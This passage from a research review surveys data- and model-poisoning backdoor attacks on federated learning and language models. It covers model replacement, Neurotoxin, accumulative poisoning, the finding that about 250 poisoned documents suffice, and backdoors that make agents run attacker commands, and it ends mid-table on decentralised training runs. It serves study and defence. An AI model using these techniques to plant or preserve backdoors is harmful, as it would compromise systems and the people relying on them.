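Bouaziz and colleagues argue that the poisoned share of real data could be well above a fraction of a percent, because an estimated 5% to 15% of Twitter accounts are bots. That is far more than the 0.1% of phones that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. But a bot that posts text for a company to collect later cannot adapt each post to a model's current parameters, so the results at a 1% share do not show what such a bot could achieve.

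An attack with poison prepared in advance has worked on a smaller scale. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, exploit a weakness of networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs. A unit whose input is negative for every example receives no gradient and may never recover. Li and colleagues put their own copy of a network into a state meant to encourage this, and searched for images whose gradients matched those computed in that state. They added 200 such images, all labelled as the same digit, to 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The network under attack started from different parameters and saw the images in random order.

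After five epochs, accuracy was about 86% to 88% in 17 of 20 versions of the experiment, compared with 96% without poison. The attacker had added only 0.33% to the training data and never adapted the poison. But a loss of 8 to 10 points is only about what would result if a model stopped recognising one of the ten digits, and the accuracy was still far above random guessing. Each version was run once, and in three of them accuracy ended at or near its normal level. The same happened when the attacker added 2,000 images, 200 for each digit, which suggests that the choice of images matters more than their number. Longer training might also have undone more of the damage.

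Poisoned steps can also make the model more vulnerable to a later one. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021), the attacker poisons a stream of incoming data to make the model increasingly sensitive to one particular batch. That batch then visibly ruins the model in a single step, before anyone monitoring its accuracy can intervene, but the attack depends on all the poisoned steps before it.

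Bouaziz and colleagues call their assumptions impractical for now. They leave it to future work to test attackers who don't know the model's parameters or who can poison only a limited number of steps.

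## Simulations in which the attack lasts only a few rounds

In most of the simulations so far, the attacker took part in nearly every round. A hijacked phone may take part in only one, so some researchers have limited the attacker to a single round or a few dozen and measured how much of the attack remained afterward. If the server does not limit the length of updates, one round is enough to plant a backdoor. Making the backdoor last while honest clients continue training is harder.

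### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, gave one malicious client one turn. The client first trains a model X that behaves like the current global model wₜ on ordinary inputs but also contains the backdoor. If the server gives each update a weight of 1/100, the client sends

100 × (X − wₜ)

and the new global model becomes

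X + (sum of the honest updates)/100

If the sum of the honest updates is small, the attacker nearly replaces the global model with its own. It doesn't need to know or estimate those updates, as it would to control the average exactly.

The experiments covered two tasks. In the first, 100 clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the attacker wanted it to label green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. In the second, about 83,000 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word of a post, and the attacker wanted it to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Each round, the server sampled ten clients for the photograph task and 100 for the text task. It applied only a tenth of the average update to the photograph model, so a single update had a weight of 1/100 in both tasks.

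The attack success rate rose to almost 100% immediately, and general accuracy did not change. A client that poisoned only its training data for one round failed to plant the backdoor. Multipliers smaller than 100 also gave high success rates. One update could plant ten text backdoors at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%, and lowered general accuracy by less than 1%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the attack's success on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of three photographs that the attacker had not trained on. The model might not have mislabelled a wider range of green cars as reliably.

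### Why the attack works best near convergence

Early in training, honest clients' updates point in similar directions and add up, because they mostly teach the model the same things, such as common words or simple shapes. Later, the updates mainly reflect peculiarities of each client's own data and largely cancel. If the model averages 100 updates, 99 honest updates of length 1 move it by 0.99 when they all point the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of only about √99, or 10, and they move the model by about 0.1.

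*Attack of the Tails* (2020), which also uses model replacement, simplifies this further by assuming that honest clients return almost exactly the model they received.

Small combined updates help the attacker because they barely disturb the replacement in the round of the attack and overwrite the backdoor more slowly afterwards. In a text experiment of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. "Near convergence" therefore covered about 90% of the run. Federated models may also keep training after deployment, which gives an attacker more chances to attack one near convergence.

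### One turn or several

Bagdasaryan and colleagues continued training for 95 rounds after a single attack, and the backdoor's success rate gradually fell. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, possibly because honest clients had more pictures resembling green cars. Text backdoors faded faster when the trigger was a common phrase or when the word the attacker wanted the model to predict was rare. Even a poor text backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

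The photograph backdoors first weakened and then partly recovered. The attacker had trained with short steps to keep its model close to the global one, so most models near the attacker's did not contain the backdoor. Honest clients took longer steps and moved away from the attacker's model, but later training often led back to a model with the backdoor. The text backdoors did not weaken in this way. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made up 94% of the text model's parameters, and clients changed only the embeddings for words in their own posts.

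An attacker whose clients are selected several times can restore a fading backdoor. On the photograph task, the server selects a single malicious client among 100 about once every ten rounds. With that 1% of clients, the attack's average success rate over 100 rounds was as high as data poisoning achieved with 20%. On the text task, eight malicious clients out of about 80,000, or 0.01%, were enough for an average success rate of 50%, though the server would select one of them only about once in 100 rounds.

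These results assume that the server accepts updates of any length. In another text experiment, the server sampled 1,000 clients per round, clipped their updates and added random noise. The backdoor then remained effective only if the attacker controlled at least about 5% of the clients in the round, or 50 clients. If 1% of all phones were malicious, a round would include about ten malicious phones on average and would practically never include 50. Settings strict enough to stop the backdoor completely also greatly reduced the model's general accuracy.

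### A quiet phase before the damage

If an attacker lowers a model's general accuracy gradually, the server may notice and intervene. The attack in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* avoids this by first preparing the model so that a single later step destroys its accuracy.

Let L(w) be the model's loss on ordinary test data and B a batch that will arrive later, called the trigger batch. (It is a batch of training data, unlike the trigger of a backdoor.) A training step on B with learning rate η changes L by approximately

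−η ∇L(w) · ∇L_B(w)

where L_B is the loss on the trigger batch. In normal training the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker looks for parameters at which L is still low but the product is strongly negative. With a learning rate of 0.1, a product of 2 lowers the loss by about 0.2, while a product of −20 raises it by about 2.

During the quiet phase, each poisoned gradient combines the honest gradient, which maintains accuracy, with a direction that makes the product more negative. A weight λ sets the balance between them. The trigger batch can be ordinary, so the attacker does not have to act in the step that does the damage.

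In the main experiment, an image classifier reached 83.38% accuracy after 20,000 clean training steps on CIFAR-10. The quiet phase lasted 1,000 steps and lowered accuracy only to 82.09%. One step on a clean trigger batch then cut it to 27.66%. Without a quiet phase, one step on a poisoned batch reduced accuracy only to 72.07%. Both results are for a gradient length limit of 10.

Tighter limits made the attack much weaker, as the accuracies after the final step show:

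| Limit on gradient length | Poisoned step, no quiet phase | Clean step after 1,000 quiet steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.12% | 21.73% |
| 10 | 72.07% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.39% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.68% | 80.98% |

With a larger λ, the attack still reduced accuracy to 61.87% at a limit of 1 and to 76.55% at a limit of 0.1. But a larger λ puts less weight on maintaining accuracy during the quiet phase, so a monitor is more likely to detect the attack. Tight limits also slow down honest training.

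The attack did less damage when the quiet phase was shorter. After 50 quiet steps, a clean trigger batch did no harm, and a poisoned one reduced accuracy to 68.68%. After 500 steps, the clean batch reduced accuracy to 41.71% and the poisoned one to 15.59%.

The collapse to 27.66% required forged gradients. In a separate test, the attacker could make only barely visible changes to the training images. Even when it changed every image in the quiet phase and in the trigger batch, the final step lowered accuracy by only about 11 percentage points. This fits the finding by Bouaziz and colleagues that attackers who can send only data are usually much weaker than those who can forge gradients.

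### One client in 100, and where the server clips

The 1,000 poisoned steps make up 4.76% of the data fed into the model, if every example in those steps counts as poisoned. But the attacker doesn't need to control whole batches. The simulation treated each of the 100 examples in a batch as a client, and an appendix to *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* gives the number of clients that must be malicious under three arrangements.

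If the server doesn't clip, one client is enough, because it can cancel the other 99 gradients.

One malicious client is also enough if the server adds up the gradients and clips only the total, because that client can still choose the total's direction. Clipping limits only how far the model moves. The clipped results in the table come from this arrangement, so a single malicious client per step could have produced the fall to 27.66%. Malicious gradients would then have made up 1,000 of the 2.1 million sent, or about 0.05%.

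If the server clips each gradient to a maximum length before adding them up, M malicious clients can contribute a total length of at most M times that limit. The number of malicious clients needed to cancel the honest gradients then depends on how closely the honest gradients align. For example, if 90 honest gradients of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 9.5, and ten malicious clients with a limit of 1 can cancel it. If all 90 point the same way, cancelling them takes 90 malicious clients.

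The attack is hard to carry out even without such clipping. A lone client must know the other clients' gradients exactly to cancel them, and the experiments gave the attacker full access to the model and the random seeds. The attacker must also take part in 1,000 steps in a row. One hospital among 100 could do that if all of them report every round. If a server instead sampled 100 phones at random each round, about 11% of all phones would have to be malicious for a 99% chance that all 1,000 rounds included at least one malicious phone.

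### How often the attacker returns

Sun and colleagues studied backdoors under harder conditions than Bagdasaryan and colleagues did. Their 3,383 clients each held about 100 handwritten digits from one person, and the server sampled 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones, but honest clients held correctly labelled examples of these sevens.

The backdoor's success depended largely on how often the attacker participated. It worked much better with one malicious client in every round (3.3% of clients) than with one in every tenth round (0.33%), and it became less effective once the malicious share fell below 1%. The backdoor also became harder to plant as the attacker tried to cover more writers, partly because honest clients then had more examples to correct the model with.

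Norm clipping, which scales down any update longer than a set limit, largely prevented the backdoor at a limit of 3, even when a malicious client took part in every round. This limit had almost no effect on general accuracy, since 90% of honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds. It also means that one malicious client among 30 can move the average by only 0.1 per round. Limits of 5 and 10 did not largely prevent the backdoor, but adding a little random noise made a limit of 5 more effective.

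Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker may not have used the best strategy under a limit on update size. It trained a small malicious update and scaled it up to the limit, without planning across several rounds. Clipping stopped this attack, but a better one might succeed at the same limit.

### Changing the parameters that others leave alone

*Neurotoxin* was designed to make backdoors last longer on servers that clip updates. It relies on a small number of parameters accounting for most of the length of a typical honest update. The attacker finds the parameters that changed most in the previous round, often the top 1%, and avoids changing them. The backdoor then depends on parameters that honest clients are less likely to overwrite. This approximates the case in which honest data give no gradient along a direction.

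The main experiments trained a next-word model on Reddit posts from 8,000 simulated devices, with ten sampled per round. The attacker wanted the model to use insults to complete phrases about groups of people. One malicious device took part in each attacked round, and the server used the tightest clipping limit that did not harm normal training. The table shows the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack before its success rate fell below 50%.

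| Setting | Attacked rounds | Lifespan, ordinary backdoor | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Three-word trigger, 100 devices per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| Three-word trigger | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| Three-word trigger, server adds noise | 40 | 13 | 41 |

Neurotoxin's gain over the ordinary backdoor was largest for the one-word trigger. Single words are common in honest clients' text, so those clients' updates quickly erased the ordinary backdoor. Noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan more than the ordinary backdoor's, because it also changes the parameters that honest clients don't change.

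In the test with 100 devices per round, the attacker sent 150 of 300,000 updates, or 0.05%. In the smaller tests with 40 attacked rounds, it sent 40 of up to 22,000 updates, or about 0.2%. If the attacked rounds are spread randomly over training, about 15 malicious devices among the 8,000 would be selected often enough to send 40 updates. But if the attack needs one malicious device in each of 40 consecutive rounds, the attacker would have to control about 800 devices to average even one per round.

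A lifespan of 154 rounds is also short compared with many training runs. The recent Gboard model trained for 5,000 rounds, so 154 rounds would be about 3% of its training. If a backdoor faded at the same rate there, the attacker would still have to be active in the last 3% of training for the backdoor to succeed more than 50% of the time in the finished model.

A server can try to counter Neurotoxin by changing only the parameters that the attacker avoids, which are those with the largest combined updates. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a defence together with clipping. In each round, the server changes only the parameters with the largest accumulated updates and saves the remaining updates for later rounds. In the *Neurotoxin* experiments, this weakened the attack on the Reddit model but did not stop it completely.

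### Backdoors that last for hundreds of rounds

Papers on newer attacks report much longer lifespans. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients could attack only between rounds 2,000 and 2,100. With no defence on the server, the success rate stayed above 90% until training ended about 900 rounds later, and the backdoor might have lasted longer in a longer run. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed all malicious clients after round 400. Its backdoor remained stable for more than 1,000 further rounds, while Neurotoxin's gradually faded in the same test.

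*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compared intermittent and continuous attacks on a system that detects crimes and accidents in surveillance video. Four agencies took part in every round, and one was malicious. The malicious agency trained the model to classify incidents filmed in low light as normal, and altered only parameters that had previously changed little. The attack began in round 50 of 1,000.

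| Attack, under plain averaging | Average loss of general accuracy | Average peak success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent | 1.66% | 56.7% |
| Continuous | 7.51% | 77.1% |

The continuous attack was stronger but easier to notice, and its effect could fade sooner. When the attacker changed only 5% of the parameters, the backdoor's success rate took 53 rounds to settle below 25% after the continuous attack and 250 rounds after the intermittent one. Kaur and colleagues suggest that gradual poisoning makes a backdoor harder to dilute.

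Whether the intermittent backdoor counts as long-lasting depends on the threshold. Averaged over all settings, its success rate stayed above 25% for 336 rounds, but above 50% for only two or three. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, uses the 50% threshold, as Neurotoxin did. The lower threshold is also harder to interpret, because even a detector without a backdoor would miss some incidents in low light. The test set had only 380 videos, half of which showed incidents.

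### When to begin

Few experiments vary only the timing of an attack. *When to Intervene?* (2026) points out this gap in research on federated reinforcement learning, in which clients train a model by trial and error. Earlier work on poisoning these systems focused on how to construct malicious updates and paid little attention to when in a client's sequence of actions to interfere.

In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 500 rounds and began the attack at different points between round 1 and round 450. The attack worked best when it began between about rounds 100 and 200, as the model approached convergence. Attacks that began latest did worse, probably because too few rounds remained for the model to learn the backdoor.

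This is consistent with the finding that one enlarged update works best late in training. In Hao and colleagues' main setting, 30% of clients were malicious and kept poisoning their data until training ended. With ten clients sampled per round, about 97% of rounds after the attack began included at least one malicious client, so starting earlier also meant attacking for longer.

The starting round also affected the trigger. The attacker used the global model from that round to compute a faint pattern that made images look like the target class. Such patterns had an average success rate of 77.39% even on a model that had never trained on poisoned data, compared with 88.83% after poisoning. Most of the success came from the pattern itself, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how well poisoning works at different times. The same problem may affect other attacks with optimised triggers, including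 some that seem to last for hundreds of rounds.

A very early attack might also do lasting damage without leaving a lasting backdoor. Panda and colleagues argue that a small change at the start can alter every later gradient, so the poisoned and clean runs drift further and further apart. Their worst-case bound on the final distance between the two models is

Λ(1 + dc)^Λ × ρ

where Λ is the sum of all the learning rates, d the number of parameters, ρ the most that the attacker can change the combined update in one round, and c a measure of how strongly the gradients react to a change in the model. For a one-layer network with 1,000 parameters, c is 1/4. The bound is then 251ρ if the learning rates add up to 1, and about 126,000ρ if they add up to 2.

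Panda and colleagues note that the bound may be loose, and their experiments do not test early attacks separately. In their smaller setting, 1% of 1,000 devices were malicious throughout training, and about one round in ten included an attacker. Clipping alone did not stop the attack, but the attacker could also act in late rounds. El Mhamdi and colleagues' digit experiment is better evidence that early damage lasts, because the models never recovered from an attack in the first 50 rounds. However, nearly half the clients were malicious in those rounds, far more than in any of the short backdoor attacks.

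## Experiments on language models: the number of poisoned samples against their share

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, so an attacker can supply poisoned data without taking part in the training. In earlier studies, the attacker usually controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens. More recent experiments suggest that for simple backdoors the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share, and that a few hundred can be enough.

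### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to test a backdoor meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using compute efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination with three random seeds.

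The measure of the attack's success was perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. The models learned the backdoor after similar numbers of poisoned documents, although the largest had by then trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

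The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and each document can affect one gradient step, so together they affect at most 250 steps. The table shows what share of training this is if each batch has 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the size Souly and colleagues used in their follow-up experiments on an existing model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Gradient steps | Steps with poisoned data, at most |
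|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 5,700 | 4.4% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 19,000 | 1.3% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 67,000 | 0.4% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 124,000 | 0.2% |

A poisoned document makes up only about 0.08% of the batch it appears in. With larger batches, a larger share of steps would include poison, but the poison would make up a smaller share of each of those batches.

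### Many samples or many steps

The follow-up experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved versions from throughout training. Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters about halfway through its original 143,000 steps. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. The researchers varied how often a batch contained poison (every step, every second step or every fifth step) and the share of poisoned samples in those batches (10%, 25% or 50%).

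For a given share of poison in each poisoned batch, the attack needed the same number of poisoned samples however many clean batches came in between. Raising that share increased the total number of poisoned samples needed, because it only slightly reduced the number of poisoned batches needed. A batch with 10% poison contains about 102 poisoned samples and one with 50% contains 512, so 1,024 poisoned samples take up ten batches at 10% but only two at 50%.

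Souly and colleagues therefore hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data, and they leave this to further research. The steps apparently need not be consecutive, since clean steps in between made little difference. One possible reason is that similar samples in one batch push the model in the same direction, and common training methods limit how far it moves in a single step. The effect appeared only when batches contained many poisoned samples, which is unlikely when an attacker scatters a few hundred documents across the web.

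In another test, the poisoned batches contained only poisoned samples. Four such batches, or 4,096 samples, gave a high attack success rate whether the model had already trained for 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 steps. At the same learning rate, the amount of earlier clean training made no difference.

### Fine-tuning, and the effect of later training

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, for example to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on datasets of up to 100,000 examples. The backdoor made it comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset.

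They summarised the results with a fitted formula for the attack success rate:

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, or about 34 out of 100,000. Training used batches of 32, so 30 examples scattered among 1,000 would affect nearly two thirds of the steps, and 34 among 100,000 only about 1%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

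With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The number needed depended strongly on the learning rate. In the smallest dataset, it fell from 90 to 20 when the learning rate was 16 times as high.

For the Llama model, poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout fine-tuning. If they all came at the beginning, later clean examples eventually removed the backdoor almost completely. If they all came at the end, 100 or more worked with a constant learning rate, but much less well if the rate fell towards zero.

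The Pythia backdoors also weakened under clean training, but slowly. The rate depended on how the poison had been distributed, even among backdoors that all started with almost perfect success. Training that directly opposed the behaviour worked much faster. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers reduced the success rate to below 30%, and similar training reduced it to almost zero for Pythia. However, a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may not have suitable examples.

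### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

Clean text, like honest clients' data, rarely contains the trigger, so it may do little to undo a backdoor. Suppose clean steps don't affect the model's response to the trigger, and each poisoned step closes 1% of the remaining gap between that response and the one the attacker wants. Then 100 poisoned steps close 63% of the original gap and 250 close 92%, whether the run has 5,700 steps or 124,000.

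The share of poisoned samples would matter again if clean training steps even slightly weakened what the model had learned about the trigger. Suppose each clean step undoes 0.01% of it. The response would then end up 78% of the way to the attacker's goal in the 600-million-parameter run, where about one step in 23 was poisoned, but only 17% of the way in the 13-billion-parameter run, where about one in 500 was. The attack succeeded equally at all sizes, which suggests either that clean text erased even less than this or that larger models compensated by learning more from each document.

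Clean examples that contain the trigger can weaken a backdoor. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested this with models that had learned an unwanted trait tied to a particular prompt. Replacing some of the training responses under that prompt with clean ones weakened the trait in every setup.

Adding clean examples, which lack the trigger, can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of them never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists written without the instruction, in response to prompts with other names or none, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. Training longer on the 5,000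 lists alone had no such effect.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the behaviour belongs to the task or to the name. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task. In their simplified model, the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, q how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one (from 0 to 1), and a and c are constants. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and q = 1, the fraction is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% with 100,000 clean ones added.

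The number of poisoned samples still mattered in these experiments, since the model needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to learn the backdoor. But once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, adding clean data weakened the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data failed to plant a backdoor that worked for all requests.

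General damage to a model follows the share more closely, because clean data directly counteract it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose. The increase was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share. They also prove that if the training loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, the damage normally grows with the square of the share, so cutting the share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. In their experiments, however, the power was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. A fixed number of poisoned documents therefore becomes less useful for an availability attack as the dataset grows, even if it can still plant a backdoor.

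### When one poisoned sample is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single sample can plant a backdoor in some models much simpler than a language model. One case is a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of f · x. Training chooses the parameters f that minimise

½‖f‖² + C × (sum of max(0, 1 − y f · x) over all examples)

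where y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and C determines how much the examples count against keeping f short.

The attacker adds one example of length r in a random direction, with the label +1. Until the classifier gives this example a score of at least 1, the example pulls f in its direction with strength Cr. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most data, so each clean example pulls back only weakly. If clean examples have length at most R and the cosine of their angle to the poisoned direction is at most τ, then n of them pull back with a strength of at most CnτR. The poisoned example therefore reaches a score of 1 if

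r(r − nτR) > 1/C

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a large enough multiple of the poisoned example to any input, and the classifier labels the result +1.

The attacker needs only one example, but its length must grow with the size of the dataset. With C = 1, R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the poisoned example must be about 100 times as long as the longest clean one in a dataset of 1,000, and 10,000 times as long in a dataset of 100,000. Such an example might be easy to detect, but Peinemann and colleagues leave that question open.

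This dependence disappears if clean data never vary in the poisoned direction, as with a pixel that is black in every image. Then τ is 0, and a length just over 1 is enough however much clean data there is. The poisoned classifier also classifies every clean input exactly as a clean classifier would. Such a direction closely resembles a trigger that never occurs in clean text.

The attacker must know the training method, the size of the dataset, the maximum length of its examples and the range of the model's outputs, but does not need to see any training data. For linear regression, the attacker must also be able to query the trained model. The theorem for neural networks covers networks of rectified linear units that have no bias terms, very wide layers and parameters that stay close to their random starting values. It does not cover the transformers used for language.

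In experiments on seven datasets, one poisoned example was often enough, even when it was far shorter than the lengths for which the attack was proven to work. In classification tasks, every input with the trigger received the attacker's label. For spam emails, CIFAR-10 photographs and voice recordings of Parkinson's patients, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one. But the pattern added to the photographs at test time was about four times as long as the longest clean image.

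An attacker cannot lengthen a document in this sense, which may help explain why language models needed a few hundred poisoned documents.

### Harder behaviours and other models

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues measured it in models that had no later safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that their result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a much larger model. Fine-tuning experiments in 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned samples matters, but also show that an attack can need many more than 250.

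In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to take an unauthorised action once the system date reached a certain year. In 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but near the threshold it depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

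The share of poisoned examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful runs in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 produced models that took the action on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues.

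Other fine-tuning experiments found much lower thresholds. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which trained only a small set of added parameters, 23 poisoned examples (4.2% of the data) were enough for a success rate above 90% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer were enough in one with 7 billion. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no simple relationship between model size and backdoor success in models of up to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked well at most sizes but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One that changed the sentiment of the output worked at 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

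The clearest limit on the figure of 250 comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor had to survive this later training and make the agent run the attacker's command. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

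With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% in all five runs, which covered every model size. With 2,500 documents, it was at most 0.1% in the smaller models and 1.4% in a single run of the largest. That run had about 122,000 gradient steps, so at most 2% of them used poisoned data.

The attack worked with much larger amounts of poisoned text. With 0.1% of the text poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the success rate for one type of trigger was 13% on the smallest model, 52% on the middle one and 93% on the largest. All three trained on the same amount of text, so the number and share of poisoned documents were the same for each, and the larger models were more vulnerable.

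Other runs by Hu and colleagues fit less well with the rule that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents, whatever their share of the text. With 50,000 poisoned documents and another type of trigger, the success rate was 20.8% for the middle-sized model, where those documents were 0.025% of the text, and 0.8% for the largest, where they were 0.01%. These results are weak evidence that the share matters, because each comes from a single run and results varied a lot between random seeds.

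### From documents to clients

A gradient step on a batch resembles a federated round in which each client computes one gradient and the server averages the gradients. One poisoned sequence in a batch of 1,024 then corresponds to one data poisoner among 1,024 equally weighted clients. So in federated learning too, the number of poisoned updates might matter more for a backdoor than their share.

Applied to phones, a requirement of 250 poisoned updates would be alarmingly low. The recent Gboard model used 32.5 million updates. If the server had drawn them evenly from 100 million phones, an attacker would have needed only about 770 phones, or 0.0008%, to send 250 of them. But no experiment has shown that 250 updates are enough in such a system, and there are several reasons to expect a higher number:

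- With 6,500 phones per round, each update counts for about a sixth as much as a sequence in a batch of 1,024.
- Language-model developers typically clip only the combined gradient of a batch. A poisoned document that the model finds very surprising can have an unusually long gradient and so more influence than an ordinary one. A federated server that clips each client's update removes this advantage, and any noise it adds can hide what remains.
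- A phone may take several local steps on poisoned text, but the server averages the result with thousands of other updates before any other client builds on it. Several steps on one phone are therefore not equivalent to several successive steps on the shared model.
- Federated backdoors often fade within a few hundred rounds once the attacker stops, so updates from early in training may contribute little to the finished model.

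The comparison also applies only to data poisoners. If the server doesn't clip updates, a model poisoner can enlarge its update and may need only one. Fendley, Staley and colleagues note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) that researchers can count poisoned update steps for model poisoning, but that these steps may not be directly comparable with poisoned examples.

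In a federation of ten hospitals, one hospital with poisoned data would send 250 poisoned updates within 250 rounds, even if it was not malicious. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* cites a 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues on federated language models, in which the poisoned data was spread across honest clients. Less than 10% of the training data was poisoned, yet the backdoor succeeded more than 85% of the time, and defences designed to find malicious clients failed to stop it.

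## Experiments on language models trained across untrusted machines

In the language-model experiments so far, the attackers supplied text and the developer's own computers did the training. Some groups now train language models over the internet on computers that belong to volunteers or separate organisations, which lets a participant corrupt the calculations themselves. One machine in a hundred can affect far more than 1% of the training, depending on how the organisers divide the work.

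### Public runs and who may join

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes what was then the largest run of this kind, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely, whereas most earlier runs had relied on contributors the organisers had approved. Participants communicated infrequently and sent heavily compressed updates, much like clients in federated learning.

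BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports more than 70 participants. If 70 contributed equally, one dishonest participant would send 1.4% of the updates, which is 140 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones. One person's share could be higher still, because in an open run one person may control several machines.

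The training run in *Agora* (2026) was also open to anyone. Over 40 days, it trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The run used 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer graphics processors, and a few machines belonging to the operators.

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents Psyche, a network meant to let anyone take part in training, with a blockchain coordinating the work. According to the company's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, it would screen the providers of computing power during a test phase and open the network over time.

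An open run has no such screening, so its organisers have to check the work instead. One problem is free-riding, which TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* describes as copying other participants' gradients. A check for free-riding might not catch an attacker who does the work and adds a backdoor.

### What one node controls

A node is one participant's machine, or a group of machines that acts as one. Organisers can divide the work among nodes in four main ways:

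| Division of the work | What a node sends | What one malicious node controls |
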